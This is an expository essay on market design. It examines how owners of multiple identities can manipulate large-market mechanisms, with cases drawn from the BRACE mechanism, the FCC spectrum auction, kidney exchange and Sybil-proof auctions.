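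### Goods that are worth more together

Truthful reporting may not be best at fixed prices if the value of one identity's purchase depends on what another identity buys. Suppose each identity has one token and can receive one shoe, and every shoe costs one token. A principal with two identities values a left shoe alone at 2, a right shoe alone at 1, two left shoes at 4 and a matching pair at 10.

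Each identity, judged separately, should rank a left shoe above a right one. If both report this ranking, the principal gets two left shoes, worth 4. If one reports the opposite ranking, she gets a pair, worth 10. She gains 6 without any change in prices, even in a market of a million identities, where her share is 0.0002%. Nag's definition of utility allows such preferences, so the theorem needs a further assumption that rules them out.

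If the second identity's report counts as truthful because the principal really wanted it to buy a right shoe, then its "true" ranking depends on what her other identity buys, and therefore on prices. Suppose the market uses real money, and a pair is worth $10 to her but a single shoe is worth nothing. A left shoe costs $4, and a right shoe costs either $4 or $7 with equal probability.

With one account that can bid $10 for the pair, she buys it only when it costs $8 and gains $1 on average. Two accounts that bid separately cannot do this, because no separate reports from them can fully express what she wants. If both bid enough to win every time, she gains $2 when right shoes are cheap and loses $1 when they are expensive, so she gains 50 cents on average. If the second account bids only $5 for a right shoe, she is left with a useless left shoe half the time and loses $1 on average.

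### Budgets that depend on reports

Reports can also change how much an identity can spend. In BRACE, an identity's budget comes mainly from the value of its endowment, and Nag allows principals to divide endowments among their identities. This gives a principal an opportunity to gain at fixed prices, even if its payoff is a simple sum.

Suppose good a costs two tokens and good b costs one, and a principal controls two identities that each own one unit of b. The first identity values a at 10, the second values it at 0, and both value b at 1. If the random additions to budgets are very small, neither identity can afford a, so both keep their units of b, for a total value of 2. If the principal reports that the first identity owns both units, that identity can exchange them for a, and the total value rises to 10. She does not need to open new accounts for this gain, though doing so could bring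 her further random additions.

Some mechanisms let a participant with a single identity raise her own budget. Highsmith (2026), in *Improving and Balancing Task Allocation with Market Design*, considers a firm that assigns tasks to workers as the tasks arrive. The main example is foster care in the United States, where agencies often assign new cases in rotation so that each caseworker gets the same number.

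Highsmith's mechanism keeps expected workloads equal but takes preferences into account. Workers report how much they value each type of task, and the mechanism uses artificial money to buy them chances of receiving future tasks. It raises the budgets of workers who would otherwise get too little work and lowers those of workers who would get too much.

With two types of task, x and y, the assignment depends only on how the workers rank by *relative valuation*, a worker's value for x divided by her value for y. Workers whose relative valuation is above the price of x divided by the price of y spend their whole budget on x, and those below it spend theirs on y. If all tasks count equally and a fraction f of them are of type x, the top nf workers get only x and the others get only y, except that at most one worker gets both.

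For example, suppose 1,000 workers each receive ten tasks on average, and half of all tasks are of type x. Type x costs two tokens and type y costs one. A worker values x at 3 and y at 2, so her relative valuation of x to y is 1.5, below the price ratio of 2.

- If she reports truthfully, she receives a budget of ten tokens and gets ten tasks of type y, worth 20 to her. Ten tokens would buy only five tasks of type x, worth 15.
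- If she reports that x is worth five times as much to her as y, she moves into the top 500. Ten tokens would now buy her only half a normal workload, so the mechanism doubles her budget. She gets ten tasks of type x, worth 30.

One worker near the cutoff has to switch from x to y, and prices hardly change. According to Highsmith, any worker who prefers x but ranks too low to receive it can profit from this lie, whatever the number of workers. The mechanism is therefore not SP-L, and a vanishing identity share does not prevent this manipulation. Azevedo and Budish's Theorem 1 does not apply because workers who get y have smaller budgets and may envy those who get x.

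Highsmith shows that when the number of task types grows along with the number of workers, the probability that a given worker can gain more than any fixed amount by lying tends to zero. The result requires that no task type dominates, that task types do not multiply faster than workers, that all tasks count equally towards a worker's load, and that preferences are sufficiently varied. Workers then get almost all their tasks from their favourite types, so they have little to gain by lying.

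Simulations put an upper limit on the possible gain by measuring how far each worker is from her best balanced assignment. With 24 workers and at most 24 task types, the average distance is about 7% of the gap between her best and worst balanced assignments. If tasks have unequal weights, it can exceed 50% and does not shrink as the market grows.

The average also falls when only the number of workers grows, although some workers can still gain. This may be because supply roughly matches preferences. If half the tasks are of type x and each worker is equally likely to prefer either type, only about √n of the n workers fail to get their favourite. But if 80% of workers prefer x, about 30% of all workers have reason to exaggerate, however many workers there are.

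Budgets can depend on reports without causing this problem. In a second mechanism, Peysakhovich and Kroer give the worse-off of two groups larger budgets to equalize the groups' average utility. The increase depends on everyone's reports, but one person's effect on it vanishes as the market grows. Her effect on prices vanishes too, since with fixed budgets she can move an item's price by at most her budget divided by the item's supply. Peysakhovich and Kroer conclude that the mechanism is SP-L.

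A principal's influence on these budgets depends on her share of the group, which may be much larger than her share of the market. Suppose she owns 100 identities in a worse-off group of 1,000, within a market of a million. She then controls 10% of the group but only 0.01% of the market. If she halves every valuation her identities report, their demand at given prices stays the same, because the mechanism treats utility as proportional to quantity and only relative valuations affect what they buy. But the group's reported average utility falls by about 5%. To restore equality, the mechanism has to raise the group's budgets by about 5%, so each of her identities can buy about 5% more.

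## Principals whose share does not vanish

According to Nag's Theorem 5, BRACE is SP-L at the principal level if and only if the largest identity share tends to zero. The price bound supports the "if" direction, but the "only if" direction needs a separate argument, because an upper limit on a principal's gain does not show that she can gain anything.

### What the theorem claims

If the largest share does not tend to zero, there is some positive number s̄ such that, in infinitely many of the growing markets, a principal owns at least s̄/2 of the identities. She need not be that large in every market. For example, the largest share could be 10% when n is even and 1/n when n is odd. A gain that stays above some positive bound in the even-numbered markets would violate principal-level SP-L, which requires the gain to be small in every market beyond some size.

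Let V(μ) be a principal's utility at market-clearing prices when the distribution of reports is μ. A *direction* h specifies which types become more common and which become rarer, and a step of size α in that direction changes a fraction α of all reports. Nag also assumes that, for some principal, V rises at a positive rate κ in some direction from the limiting distribution μ⁰. By the theorem, principals with shares of at least s̄/2 can then gain at least some fixed amount η > 0 in infinitely many markets.

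### An error in the proof, and a repair

The proof starts at the limiting distribution. For a small enough step α,

V(μ⁰ + αh) − V(μ⁰) ≥ κα/2.

In a finite market, the distribution of truthful reports, μₙ, differs slightly from μ⁰. Nag considers markets large enough for this difference to be at most α, and allows for it with a constant L_V: changing a fraction d of the reports changes V by at most L_V × d. After these allowances, the gain is at least

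(κ/2 − 3L_V) × α.

This number is always negative. The rate κ is how fast V rises in one particular direction, and V cannot change faster than L_V in any direction. So κ is at most L_V, and the bracket is at most −2.5 × L_V.

Because the bracket may be negative, Nag proposes replacing h with a mixture of h and −h. But such a mixture is only a shorter step in the same direction or a step in the opposite one. It cannot increase κ, and it leaves the term 3L_V unchanged. Choosing a smaller α does not help either, because it shrinks the gain and the allowances in proportion.

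The trouble is that the proof lets the gap between μₙ and μ⁰ be as large as the principal's own step. To repair it, hold α fixed while n grows. Let eₙ be the distance between μₙ and μ⁰, and let rₙ be the rounding error that arises because she can only change whole reports. The same steps then show that her gain is at least

κα/2 − L_V × (2eₙ + rₙ).

Both errors tend to zero as the market grows, while κα/2 stays the same, so the gain is at least κα/4 in every sufficiently large market.

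For example, suppose κ and L_V are both 1 and α is 5%. The printed bound is then −0.125 in every market. If truthful reports are independent draws from two equally likely types, the distance eₙ is typically about 0.004 with 10,000 identities and 0.0004 with a million, so the repaired bound is about 0.017 in the smaller market and 0.024 in the larger one.

### What the repair still needs

Nag assumes that some principal is large and that some principal would benefit from a change in the reports. The proof treats them as the same principal, with the justification "relabel if necessary". But relabeling does not change anyone's preferences, so the large principal may not be the one who would benefit.

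In the market for goods a and b, 20% of identities prefer b, which is free. Suppose one principal owns all of these identities, and everyone else owns a single identity and wants a. The small owners would benefit from a lower price for a, so the theorem's condition on utility holds. The large principal already gets b through every identity, so she gains nothing by lying, and the small owners have almost no influence on the price. Truthful reporting is therefore nearly optimal for everyone in a large market, even though one principal always owns a fifth of the identities.

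If different principals are large in different markets, each needs a favourable direction, and the rates κ must not shrink toward zero along the sequence of markets.

The large principal must also be able to produce the favourable change with her own identities, because she can replace only the reports she would otherwise submit truthfully. For example, if all her identities want one unit, she cannot make bidders who ask for ten units ask for nine, even if that would benefit her. If h makes type t rarer at rate h⁻(t), a step of size α requires her to own identities of type t that make up at least α × h⁻(t) of the market, and a large total share does not guarantee that she owns enough of that type.

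Finally, V leaves out the principal's loss when false reports make her identities buy the wrong goods. This omission only loosened the upper bound in the positive half of the theorem, but here it can make an unprofitable lie look profitable.

The principal described earlier, in the market for a and b, can lower the price of a by reporting that half of her identities prefer b. If those identities value a at 1 and b at 0.99, she gains from the lie only when her share exceeds about 1.6%. With a constant share of 1%, she has no reason to lie in a market of any size, even though the lie raises V and her own identities can produce the change.

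A constant share is more dangerous in the market with linear demand. There, any constant share gives the principal a lasting gain per identity, provided she can make her lies as small as she likes.

The "if and only if" claim therefore holds only in markets where principals whose share does not vanish can gain from misreporting, by an amount that does not shrink as the market grows. In other markets, a vanishing share is sufficient under Nag's assumptions but not necessary.

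### Large bidders who cannot lower the price

A large bidder may care a lot about the price and still be unable to change it profitably. *Non-manipulability of uniform price auctions with a large number of objects* (Tajika and Kazumura, 2018) studies uniform-price auctions in which the number of units grows but the number of bidders stays fixed. With two bidders, each has an identity share of 50% no matter how many units are for sale.

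In one example, a bidder's influence on the price remains as the number of units grows. Bidder 1 values her first unit at 20 and each further unit at 10. Bidder 2 values his first unit at 25 and each further unit at 5. If the seller offers 1,000 units and both report truthfully, bidder 1 buys 999 of them at a price of 10. If she reports that each further unit is worth only 8, she still buys 999 units, but the price falls to 8. She saves 1,998, and her saving grows with the number of units.

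Now suppose bidder 2 also values each further unit at 10. Bidder 1 then cannot profit by misreporting, even though she controls half of the identities. If she reports a value below 10 for her further units, bidder 2 takes them and the price remains 10. If she also reports less than 10 for her first unit, she wins nothing.

The *no monopoly* condition generalises this case. It rules out a bidder who, beyond some quantity, values each additional unit more than every rival does. At least two bidders must therefore share the highest marginal value in the limit. Tajika and Kazumura prove that, under this condition and two technical ones, no bidder can expect to gain more than ε by lying if the others report truthfully and the number of units is large enough.

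Their proof compares the uniform-price auction with a Vickrey auction, in which a bidder pays the value her purchases deny to others. If a rival values additional units at nearly the market price, the bidder pays almost the same total in both auctions. Truthful reporting is optimal in the Vickrey auction, so it is nearly optimal in the uniform-price auction.

The two technical conditions are that the set of possible valuations is finite and that marginal values approach their limits quickly. The second is needed because even a tiny change in price matters to someone who buys a huge number of units. Suppose two bidders value their first unit at 1, their second at 1/2, their third at 1/3 and so on. Neither is a monopolist in the limit, but if one of them divides all her reported values by 1.66, she gains about 0.11 however many units the seller offers.

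Some important auctions have many units and few bidders. Tajika and Kazumura cite Canadian auctions of three-month treasury bills between 1998 and 2003, which had 17 participants on average and never fewer than 11. An earlier version of their paper, *Non-manipulability of Walrasian mechanisms in economies with a large number of objects* (2016), mentions a US spectrum auction with nearly 1,600 licences and only 70 bidders. Competition of this kind might explain why some studies found negligible bid shading in treasury auctions with as few as 13 bidders.

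### Older theory on large traders among small ones

Long before they studied identities, economists asked whether prices can be competitive when some traders are large. They used the mixed models Aumann had suggested, in which a few large traders (atoms) trade among a continuum of small ones. The answer depends on what the large traders can do.

The criterion in *Oligopoly in Markets with a Continuum of Traders* (Shitovitz, 1973) is the *core*, the set of allocations that no group of traders could improve on by trading only among themselves. *Atomic Cournotian Traders May Be Walrasian* (Codognato, Ghosal and Tonin, 2014) uses an example from Shitovitz that shows how a monopolist can benefit. A continuum of small traders together own four units of good 1, and one large trader owns four units of good 2. Everyone's utility is √x₁ + √x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the quantities consumed.

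At competitive prices, the large trader ends up with two units of each good, and the small traders together end up with the other two. But the core also contains an allocation that gives the large trader three units of each good and the small traders one. The small traders' utility is then √1 + √1 = 2, the same as if they had kept their four units of good 1 and not traded.

Adding a second large trader with the same endowment and preferences removes this possibility. Shitovitz proved that the core of such a market contains only competitive allocations, even though two traders hold the entire supply of one good.

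Okuno, Postlewaite and Roberts (1980), in *Oligopoly and Competition in Large Markets*, questioned whether the core is the right tool for studying such markets. According to Codognato and colleagues, the three found Shitovitz's result so counterintuitive that they turned to a model in which each trader independently decides how much to offer for sale. In this model, if two identical large traders both consume some of each good in equilibrium, the outcome is not competitive. The large traders still influence prices, although the small traders' influence is negligible.

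The version of the example with two large traders shows why. At the competitive allocation, each sells about 1.66 of her four units. If one of them sells only one unit while everyone else's offers stay the same, her utility rises from about 2.61 to 2.67. The core condition does not rule out this gain because it applies only to groups that break away, and a trader who holds back some of her goods still trades with everyone else.

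Codognato and colleagues also find cases in which large traders behave competitively in the model with independent offers. When every trader starts with only one of the two goods, an equilibrium is competitive if and only if each large trader ends up consuming none of one good.

In one example, two large traders each own four units of good 2 and have utility √x₁ + x₂/30. Selling the last unit raises a trader's utility by about 0.076, after allowing for the lower price she gets for her other units. Keeping it adds only 1/30, about 0.033, so she sells everything, as she would if she took prices as given. If keeping a unit added 0.1, she would hold some back.

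| Work | What a large party can do | Misreporting? | When her size gives no advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shitovitz | Form groups that trade among themselves | No | For example, when all large traders are of the same type and there are at least two |
| Codognato and colleagues | Choose how much to offer | No | When every large trader consumes none of one good |
| Tajika and Kazumura | Report false values | Yes | When a rival has the same marginal value in the limit, under two technical conditions |

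Holding back goods resembles understating how much one wants to sell, so the models with independent offers are a better guide to coordinated misreports than the core is. But these models leave out the rule that turns reports into trades, and under such a rule a principal may be unable to withhold exactly the quantity she wants.

### Television stations in the US spectrum auction

A recent auction shows how much the distinction between identities and owners can matter. In 2016 and 2017, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US communications regulator, bought broadcast licences from television stations for $10.1 billion and sold the spectrum to mobile carriers for $19.6 billion. *Ownership Concentration and Strategic Supply Reduction* (Doraszelski, Seim and colleagues, 2025) studies the part of the auction in which stations offered to give up their licences.

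That part worked as follows.

1. The FCC offered each station a price equal to a common clock price, which started at 900, multiplied by the station's *broadcast volume*. This number was higher for stations that reached more people or were harder to fit onto a new channel.
2. The clock price fell in rounds. In each round, a station could withdraw from the auction and stay on the air.
3. After each withdrawal, the FCC checked whether it could still find a channel for each remaining station. If it could not, that station's price froze, and the station gave up its licence at that price.

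An owner with one station does best to withdraw when the offer falls to what the station is worth as a business. Only other stations' withdrawals can freeze the price at which she sells, so truthful bidding is a dominant strategy for her in a market of any size. An owner with several stations can use one to raise the price for another.

Suppose only one of three stations can stay on the air, and each has a broadcast volume of 1. One firm owns station A, worth 100, and station B, worth 300. Another firm owns station C, worth 500. If everyone bids truthfully, C withdraws when the price reaches 500. The first firm then sells A and B for 500 each, gaining 400 + 200 = 600.

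The firm does better by withdrawing B at the start, which amounts to reporting that B is worth at least 900. B takes the only channel, so A and C sell for 900 each. The firm gains 800 on A and still owns B. The FCC buys two stations in both cases, but it pays 1,800 instead of 1,000, and viewers lose the station worth 500 instead of the one worth 300.

In general, if the clock price would be P under truthful bidding, withholding B raises the firm's profit when

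(900 − P) × φ_A > P × φ_B − v_B,

where φ_A and φ_B are the stations' broadcast volumes and v_B is the value of B. The left side is the extra money for A, and the right side is the profit the firm gives up by not selling B. In the example, 400 is greater than 200. The best station to withhold is one with a low broadcast volume and a high value as a business.

### How concentrated were the owners?

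Doraszelski and colleagues count 482 owners of 1,670 eligible stations that broadcast on UHF, the frequency band that mattered most. Of these owners, 302 had one station each, and the other 180 owned 1,368 stations, or 82% of the total.

National shares understate an owner's influence, because a station competes mainly with others nearby for channels. The 202 local markets had an average of 8.27 stations and 6.49 owners. Someone with two stations in an average market therefore owned about 24% of the stations there, but only 0.12% of those in the country. In 124 of the markets, at least one owner had more than one station. Adding more cities to the auction would have reduced national shares without changing these local ones.

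To estimate the effect of withholding, Doraszelski and colleagues worked out each station's value from data on revenue, costs and past sales. They then simulated the auction with all stations bidding truthfully, and again with owners of several stations in a local market able to either bid truthfully for each station or withhold it.

| Spectrum the FCC aimed to clear | Simulated increase in payments from withholding |
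|---|---|
| 126 MHz, the initial target | 42.4% |
| 84 MHz, the final target | 13.5% |

Single-station owners benefited almost as much as the others, because higher prices helped them too. Withholding relatively few stations was enough to raise prices this much.

The simulation also suggests that a rule preventing owners from withdrawing only the stations unlikely to earn much in the auction would have removed between 71% and 89% of the increase, depending on the target. This rule applies to each owner's stations as a group, so the auctioneer has to know who owns which stations.

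These percentages come from a simplified model in which every eligible station takes part and owners coordinate only within local markets. The model substantially underpredicts actual payments. Doraszelski and colleagues attribute much of the gap to these two assumptions, which they argue make the estimates conservative.

### What owners actually did

The behaviour of real owners is consistent with withholding but does not prove it. About 54% of independently owned stations took part in the auction, compared with 40% of chain-owned stations. Chains could have kept stations out to raise prices, but their stations may also have been worth more on the air.

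Between 2011 and 2015, three private equity firms bought 48 stations for about $380 million, often several in one area. One firm bought 11 in the Pittsburgh market alone.

| Firm | Stations bought | Sold in the auction (profit) | Sold soon afterwards (loss) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LocusPoint | 10 | 2 ($8.8 million) | 7 ($19.4 million) |
| NRJ | 15 | 7 ($527.2 million) | 7 ($3.5 million) |
| OTA | 23 | 10 ($402.0 million) | 12 ($1.6 million) |

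The firms sold only 19 of their 48 stations in the auction and soon sold another 26 elsewhere at a loss. Doraszelski and colleagues argue that this is hard to explain if the firms planned simply to resell the stations to the FCC. A firm that withheld some stations to raise the price of others would have this pattern of profits and losses.

But disappointed speculators might have a similar record. At the initial target of 126 MHz, station owners demanded $86.4 billion, while carriers offered $23.1 billion. The FCC then lowered its target three times, so it needed fewer stations than the firms may have expected when they bought theirs. The three firms owned only 4% of the stations that belonged to multi-station owners. Most of the concentration in ownership long predated the auction, so a ban on speculative purchases would have left most of the incentive in place.

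### Patients and donors in kidney exchange

Hospitals that take part in kidney exchange also control many reports. A patient who needs a kidney may have a willing donor who is incompatible with her. Two such pairs can swap, so each patient receives a kidney from the other's donor. Hospitals can submit their pairs to a national platform or arrange swaps among their own patients.

Suppose one hospital has pairs H1 and H2, and another has pair K1. H2 can swap with either of the others, but H1 and K1 cannot swap with each other. If the first hospital submits both of its pairs, the platform can arrange only one swap. If the platform picks that swap at random, the first hospital expects 1.5 transplants for its own patients. The hospital gets two if it arranges the swap between H1 and H2 itself.

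This gain doesn't depend on prices, since there are none, or on the hospital's share of the national pool. It persists in a pool of any size if H1 can swap only with H2 and the platform gives H1 no priority. In a larger pool, H1 may find other partners, which weakens the reason to withhold. Having many compatible partners in the pool therefore protects against withholding, but a small identity share alone does not.

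Internal swaps can also reduce the total number of transplants. Suppose a fourth pair, K2, could swap with H1. A platform with all four pairs could then match H1 with K2 and H2 with K1, and four patients would receive kidneys. If the first hospital instead swaps H1 with H2, only two patients receive them. The hospital's own two patients receive kidneys either way, so if it considers only them, it has no reason to prefer the platform's matches.

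Agarwal, Ashlagi and colleagues (2019), in *Market Failure in Kidney Exchange*, document that hospitals arrange most exchange transplants themselves instead of using national platforms. They estimate that fixing the market's failures could increase transplants by 30 to 63%. Kidney exchange provided transplants for about 800 US patients a year, according to a National Bureau of Economic Research summary with the same title. At that scale, the increase would be roughly 240 to 500 transplants a year.

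The fragmentation is observed, but the possible increase is an estimate and also reflects problems other than strategic withholding. Agarwal and colleagues find that hospitals consider only part of the benefit to their patients and that platforms do not reward hospitals well enough for submitting patients and donors. They conclude that an efficient market would require either a mandate or new mechanisms along with changes to hospital reimbursement. Better rewards could make it worthwhile for a hospital to submit pairs it could match internally, since these may be the pairs that help other hospitals' patients most.

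## Creating extra identities

The television owners and hospitals could withhold only stations and patients that really existed, but an online account need not correspond to a real person or asset. Someone who opens extra accounts adds reports to the market instead of changing reports she already controls, so a limit on what she can gain by lying in her existing reports does not cover what she gains from the new accounts.

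Computer scientists call creating extra identities a *Sybil attack*. Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* (2002) considers networks that protect a file by storing copies on several machines. If one machine poses as several, that machine may end up holding all the copies. Auction theorists use the term *false-name bids*, which *The Effect of False-name Bids in Combinatorial Auctions* (Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara, 2002) defines as bids that one bidder submits under several identifiers, such as email addresses. The paper calls an auction *false-name-proof* if every bidder does best to report truthfully under a single name, whatever the others do.

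### False names in a Vickrey auction

The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) auction extends the Vickrey auction to bundles of different goods. It chooses the allocation with the highest total reported value, and each winner pays the value that the other bidders lose because she takes part. A bidder with only one identity always does best by reporting truthfully.

In an example from Yokoo and colleagues, two goods are for sale. Ana values each at 7 and both at 14. Ben wants only the pair, which he values at 12.

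- If Ana bids under one name, she wins both goods. Without her, Ben would have won a pair worth 12 to him, so she pays 12 and gains 2.
- If she opens a second account and bids 7 for a different good from each, the accounts win one good each. Without either account, Ben would win the pair, worth 12. With it, the only other winner is Ana's other account, which gets a good worth 7. Each account therefore pays 12 − 7 = 5. Ana pays 10 in total and gains 4.

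The auction treats the 7 that goes to her other account as a benefit to somebody else, and lowers her payment accordingly.

Yokoo and colleagues prove that no false-name-proof auction for bundles is always efficient, so a different payment rule cannot solve the problem. To illustrate their argument, suppose such an auction existed. Ana wants only the first of two goods and Carla wants only the second. Each values hers at 10, and Ben values the pair at 12. Efficiency requires Ana and Carla to win. Ana would still win if she reported any value above 2, and the auction cannot charge her more than she reports, so she never has to pay more than about 2. The same is true of Carla.

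Now suppose one bidder who values each good at 10 replaces the two women. She could get both goods for about 4 by posing as Ana and Carla, so a false-name-proof auction can charge her no more than that when she bids under her own name. But then a bidder who values each good at only 5 would claim to value each at 10. She would pay about 4 for a pair worth 10 to her, although efficiency requires Ben to win it. She therefore gains by lying, which contradicts the assumption.

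The VCG auction is false-name-proof if the goods are *substitutes* for every bidder, meaning that a rise in the price of one good never makes anyone give up another. Identical units are substitutes when each additional unit is worth no more to a bidder than the one before. In the introduction's sale of two units, Ana would pay 40 for both in a Vickrey auction. If she bid for one unit from each of two accounts, each account would displace Ben's bid of 40 and pay 40, so she would pay 80 in total.

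In these auctions, a second account changes only what its owner pays. If a new account also comes with its own budget, a large market does not protect against manipulation through extra accounts.

### A budget for every account

Suppose 1,000 participants each receive 100 tokens of artificial money to spend on 5,000 hours of laboratory time. The market clears at 20 tokens an hour, and everyone gets five hours.

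One participant opens a second account, which also receives 100 tokens. The price rises to 20.02 tokens an hour, and her two accounts buy 9.99 hours between them. With n participants and five hours available per participant, she gets 10n/(n + 1) hours, while her identity share is 2/(n + 1). As the market grows, her identity share tends to zero and her gain rises towards five hours.

She gains because the second account doubles what she can spend, while the price moves by only 0.1%, which is within Nag's price bound. Both accounts can report truthfully, and neither could gain by changing its report, so she can benefit even if the mechanism is SP-L.

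The other participants lose about 0.005 hours each, too little to notice. If half of them also open a second account, the price rises to 30 tokens. People with two accounts then get 6.67 hours and people with one get 3.33. If everybody opens a second account, the price is double what it was originally, and everyone is back to five hours.

Some proposed mechanisms give each participant a budget, including approximate competitive equilibrium from equal incomes and a random-budget mechanism in *Efficiency, Envy, and Incentives in Combinatorial Assignment*. If two popular courses cost 60 tokens each, a student with one 100-token account can buy only one of them, but a student with two such accounts can buy both. A university can prevent this because it knows who its students are.

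Accounts need not have equal budgets. The same paper notes that food banks receive artificial money according to the number of people they serve. A food bank that registered as two would have to divide its clients between the two accounts, and its total budget would stay the same.

Lotteries and purchase limits are as vulnerable to extra identities as equal budgets are. If a lottery has one prize for every ten entries, a second entry nearly doubles a person's chance of winning, however many people enter. *On Sybil-Proof Mechanisms* (Pan, Mazorra and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of concert organisers who sell tickets cheaply so that fans with less money can go. Organisers may cap the number of tickets per buyer, but resellers get around the cap by posing as many different buyers.

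### Dividing an endowment

BRACE is less exposed to extra identities because its budgets come mainly from endowments. The Zurich Center for Market Design's *Matching & Resource Allocation* page lists time banks, where members exchange hours of work, as an intended use of BRACE. A new account with no hours to offer would have almost nothing to spend.

An extra account would still receive a random addition, but an owner of k of the n accounts can expect only k/n of the fixed total, δ. If the total is 0.01 tokens and there are 1,000 accounts, ten accounts together expect 0.0001 tokens. To expect half the total, she would need as many accounts as everybody else combined. She also cannot wait to see which account gets the largest addition and put her goods there, because the mechanism draws the additions after the accounts have reported.

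Dividing her goods among several accounts does not let her buy more at the same prices either, because one account with all the goods could afford everything the separate accounts buy. Apart from the small additions, extra accounts help her only if they change prices or get around a limit on what one account may receive. All this assumes that somebody checks endowments, since an account that could report nonexistent goods would have as much to spend as a real participant.

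Nag presents a split endowment as the standard example of a Sybil attack on BRACE. The market has one unit each of goods A, B, C and D. A principal's single identity owns A and would accept either A alone or A with B. Two other identities own C and D and want only those. Nag supposes that all four goods initially have the same price.

The principal then replaces her identity with two, each owning a half chance of A. One reports that it accepts only A, and the other reports that it accepts only B. According to Nag, this inflates the demand for B and can raise both B's price and the principal's expected utility.

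The example does not support that conclusion. Nag does not calculate prices or utilities after the split. The principal wants to buy B and owns none, so a higher price for it would hurt her. The example also violates the model's requirement that endowments add up to the supply, because nobody owns B.

The equal starting prices can't be right either. At positive prices, BRACE requires expected demand for each good to slightly exceed its supply of one unit, but each good has only one possible buyer, who takes at most one unit. If the goods were free, the principal's original identity would get both A and B, so she would have no reason to split it.

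### Fairness between accounts and between owners

BRACE also guarantees a form of fairness called *justified envy-freeness*, which means that no identity prefers what another receives if the other brought no more to the market. Nag's Proposition 4 states that an allocation can satisfy this condition between identities but violate it between principals. Nag doesn't include a proof, but a small example is enough to show this.

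Ana and Ben each own two units of good b and would like two units of good a. The goods have the same price, and the exchange allows each account at most one unit of a. Ana uses one account and gets one unit of each good. Ben puts one unit of b in each of two accounts and exchanges both for a. Comparing the accounts gives no one a justified complaint, since Ana prefers her own bundle to the single unit of a in either of Ben's accounts. But Ana brought as much as Ben did, and she would rather have his two units of a.

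This example depends on the limit of one unit per account. Without it, Ana could have bought two units of a herself. More generally, an owner who keeps all her goods in one account can afford anything bought by an owner whose goods were worth no more, except for differences in the random additions. Nag's proposition is only that some allocation has the problem. This is weaker than the paper's claim elsewhere that BRACE's own fairness guarantees fail to carry over. Those guarantees do fail where accounts face limits like this one. Under equal budgets they fail even without such a limit, because an owner with two accounts has twice as much to spend.

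### Too many accounts for a fixed supply

Nag's Proposition 5 states that BRACE equilibria no longer exist if one principal's share of the identities tends to one. The proof assumes that the supply of each good stays fixed while the number of her identities grows without limit, and that each receives, in expectation, at least a fixed amount β > 0 of one good.

If there are 100 units, δ is 1% and each account expects at least 0.1 units, the market can serve at most 101/0.1 = 1,010 accounts. The contradiction is that any more accounts would require more units than are available.

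The supply would run out just as quickly if each account belonged to a different person. The proof uses only the number of accounts, not the principal's share.

BRACE has market-clearing prices in every finite market, including each market in this sequence, so the argument also does not show that equilibria disappear. Instead, the assumed minimum must fail, with some accounts expecting less than β as accounts multiply. Nag concludes from the proposition that identities should be costly to create. The proposition does not support this conclusion, although there are other good reasons for it.

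### What an account has to cost

Nag's Proposition 6 says how costly identities must be. Let C(k, n) be the cost of maintaining k identities in a market of n. A principal has nothing to gain from Sybils in a large market, according to the proposition, if

C(k, n) ≥ k × K × n^(−1/2 + e) + (L × L_Z/γ) × k/n.

The first term covers lies by individual identities, and the second covers the gain from moving prices. K is a constant from Azevedo and Budish's bound, and e can be arbitrarily small.

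If a principal has 1,000 identities in a market of a million, all the constants are one and e is ignored, the required cost is 1,000 × 0.001 + 0.001 = 1.001. That is about 0.001 per identity, on a scale where one identity's utility runs from 0 to 1. Nearly all of it comes from the lies of individual identities. The required cost per identity falls as the market grows, to about 0.0001 in a market of 100 million.

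Counting the price gain once for every identity raises the total to 2. The inequality also leaves out anything she gains at unchanged prices, such as by getting a matching pair of goods or avoiding a purchase limit. The largest omission is the money that comes with each account. If each account received an equal budget worth 1 to its owner, 999 extra accounts could gain her up to 999, against a required cost of 1.001. BRACE largely avoids this problem, but the inequality is unreliable for mechanisms with equal budgets.

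Mazorra Roig and Della Penna (2023), in *The Cost of Sybils, Credible Commitments, and False-Name Proof Mechanisms*, build their model around the cost of creating an identity. They observe that ordinary mechanism design in effect assumes this cost is infinite, while most work on false names assumes it is zero. In their example, a reward of 10 is split equally among all accounts, and each account costs 0.1. A player who faces three other accounts earns 10/4 − 0.1 = 2.4 with one account and 10 × 2/5 − 0.2 = 3.8 with two. She does best with 14 accounts, which earn her about 6.8.

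The other players can reason the same way. With four players, each opens 18 or 19 accounts in equilibrium. Each still gets a quarter of the reward but keeps only about 0.6 after paying for the accounts, so together they spend roughly 7.5 of the 10 on accounts. Making accounts ten times cheaper would not reduce this waste, because everyone would open about ten times as many.

A high enough fee per account stops players from creating extra accounts, but honest players pay it too. With four players, a second account raises a player's share of the reward from 2.5 to 4, so a fee of 1.5 per account removes the incentive and leaves each honest player with 1. Honest players keep even less in larger groups. If the reward is 2.5 per player, the fee for n players has to be 2.5 × (n − 1)/(n + 1). With 1,000 players, the fee is about 2.495 and each honest player keeps about 0.005.

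Fees work better when a second budget is worth less to its owner than her first. Suppose a researcher values her first five hours of laboratory time at $50 and the next five at $20. A fee of $25 per account deters her from opening a second account, but she still gains $25 from the first. Unlike Nag's required cost, this fee cannot keep shrinking as the market grows. It must stay at $20 or more, because the extra hours are worth $20 to her in a market of any size.

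### Mechanisms that withstand free accounts

If accounts cost nothing, the designer can try to make extra ones useless. For the shared reward, each account's payment must then at least halve whenever another account joins. Otherwise a player could open one more account and collect two payments that add up to more than her old one. Mazorra Roig and Della Penna show that the best such rule pays out a fraction n/2^(n−1) of the reward when there are n accounts. Four accounts together receive half the reward, while ten receive about 2%, and the rest is not paid out.

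Auctions do better, but the choice is narrow. Pan and colleagues consider the sale of one item under five conditions:

- The item always goes to somebody.
- The rules treat all bidders alike.
- Bidders who value the item at zero pay nothing.
- Truthful bidding is always best.
- Nobody can gain by adding an account to her truthful bid.

Only the second-price auction with ties broken at random meets all five conditions. Any rule that does not always choose the highest bidder, such as a lottery among the bidders, violates at least one.

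Their proof starts with one bidder who values the item highly and others who all share the same lower value. She can add an account that bids like the others. If the rule gives these lower bidders some chance of winning, her new account gets an equal share of that chance, and she profits whenever it wins. To remove her incentive, the rule must make her existing account lose at least that much whenever an account is added. As long as the lower bidders' combined chance stays above some fixed level, the required losses are proportional to 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, .... These fractions add up to infinity, but she has only a finite amount to lose. With enough bidders, the lower bidders' combined chance must therefore come arbitrarily close to zero. Pan and colleagues then show that it must be exactly zero even with two bidders.

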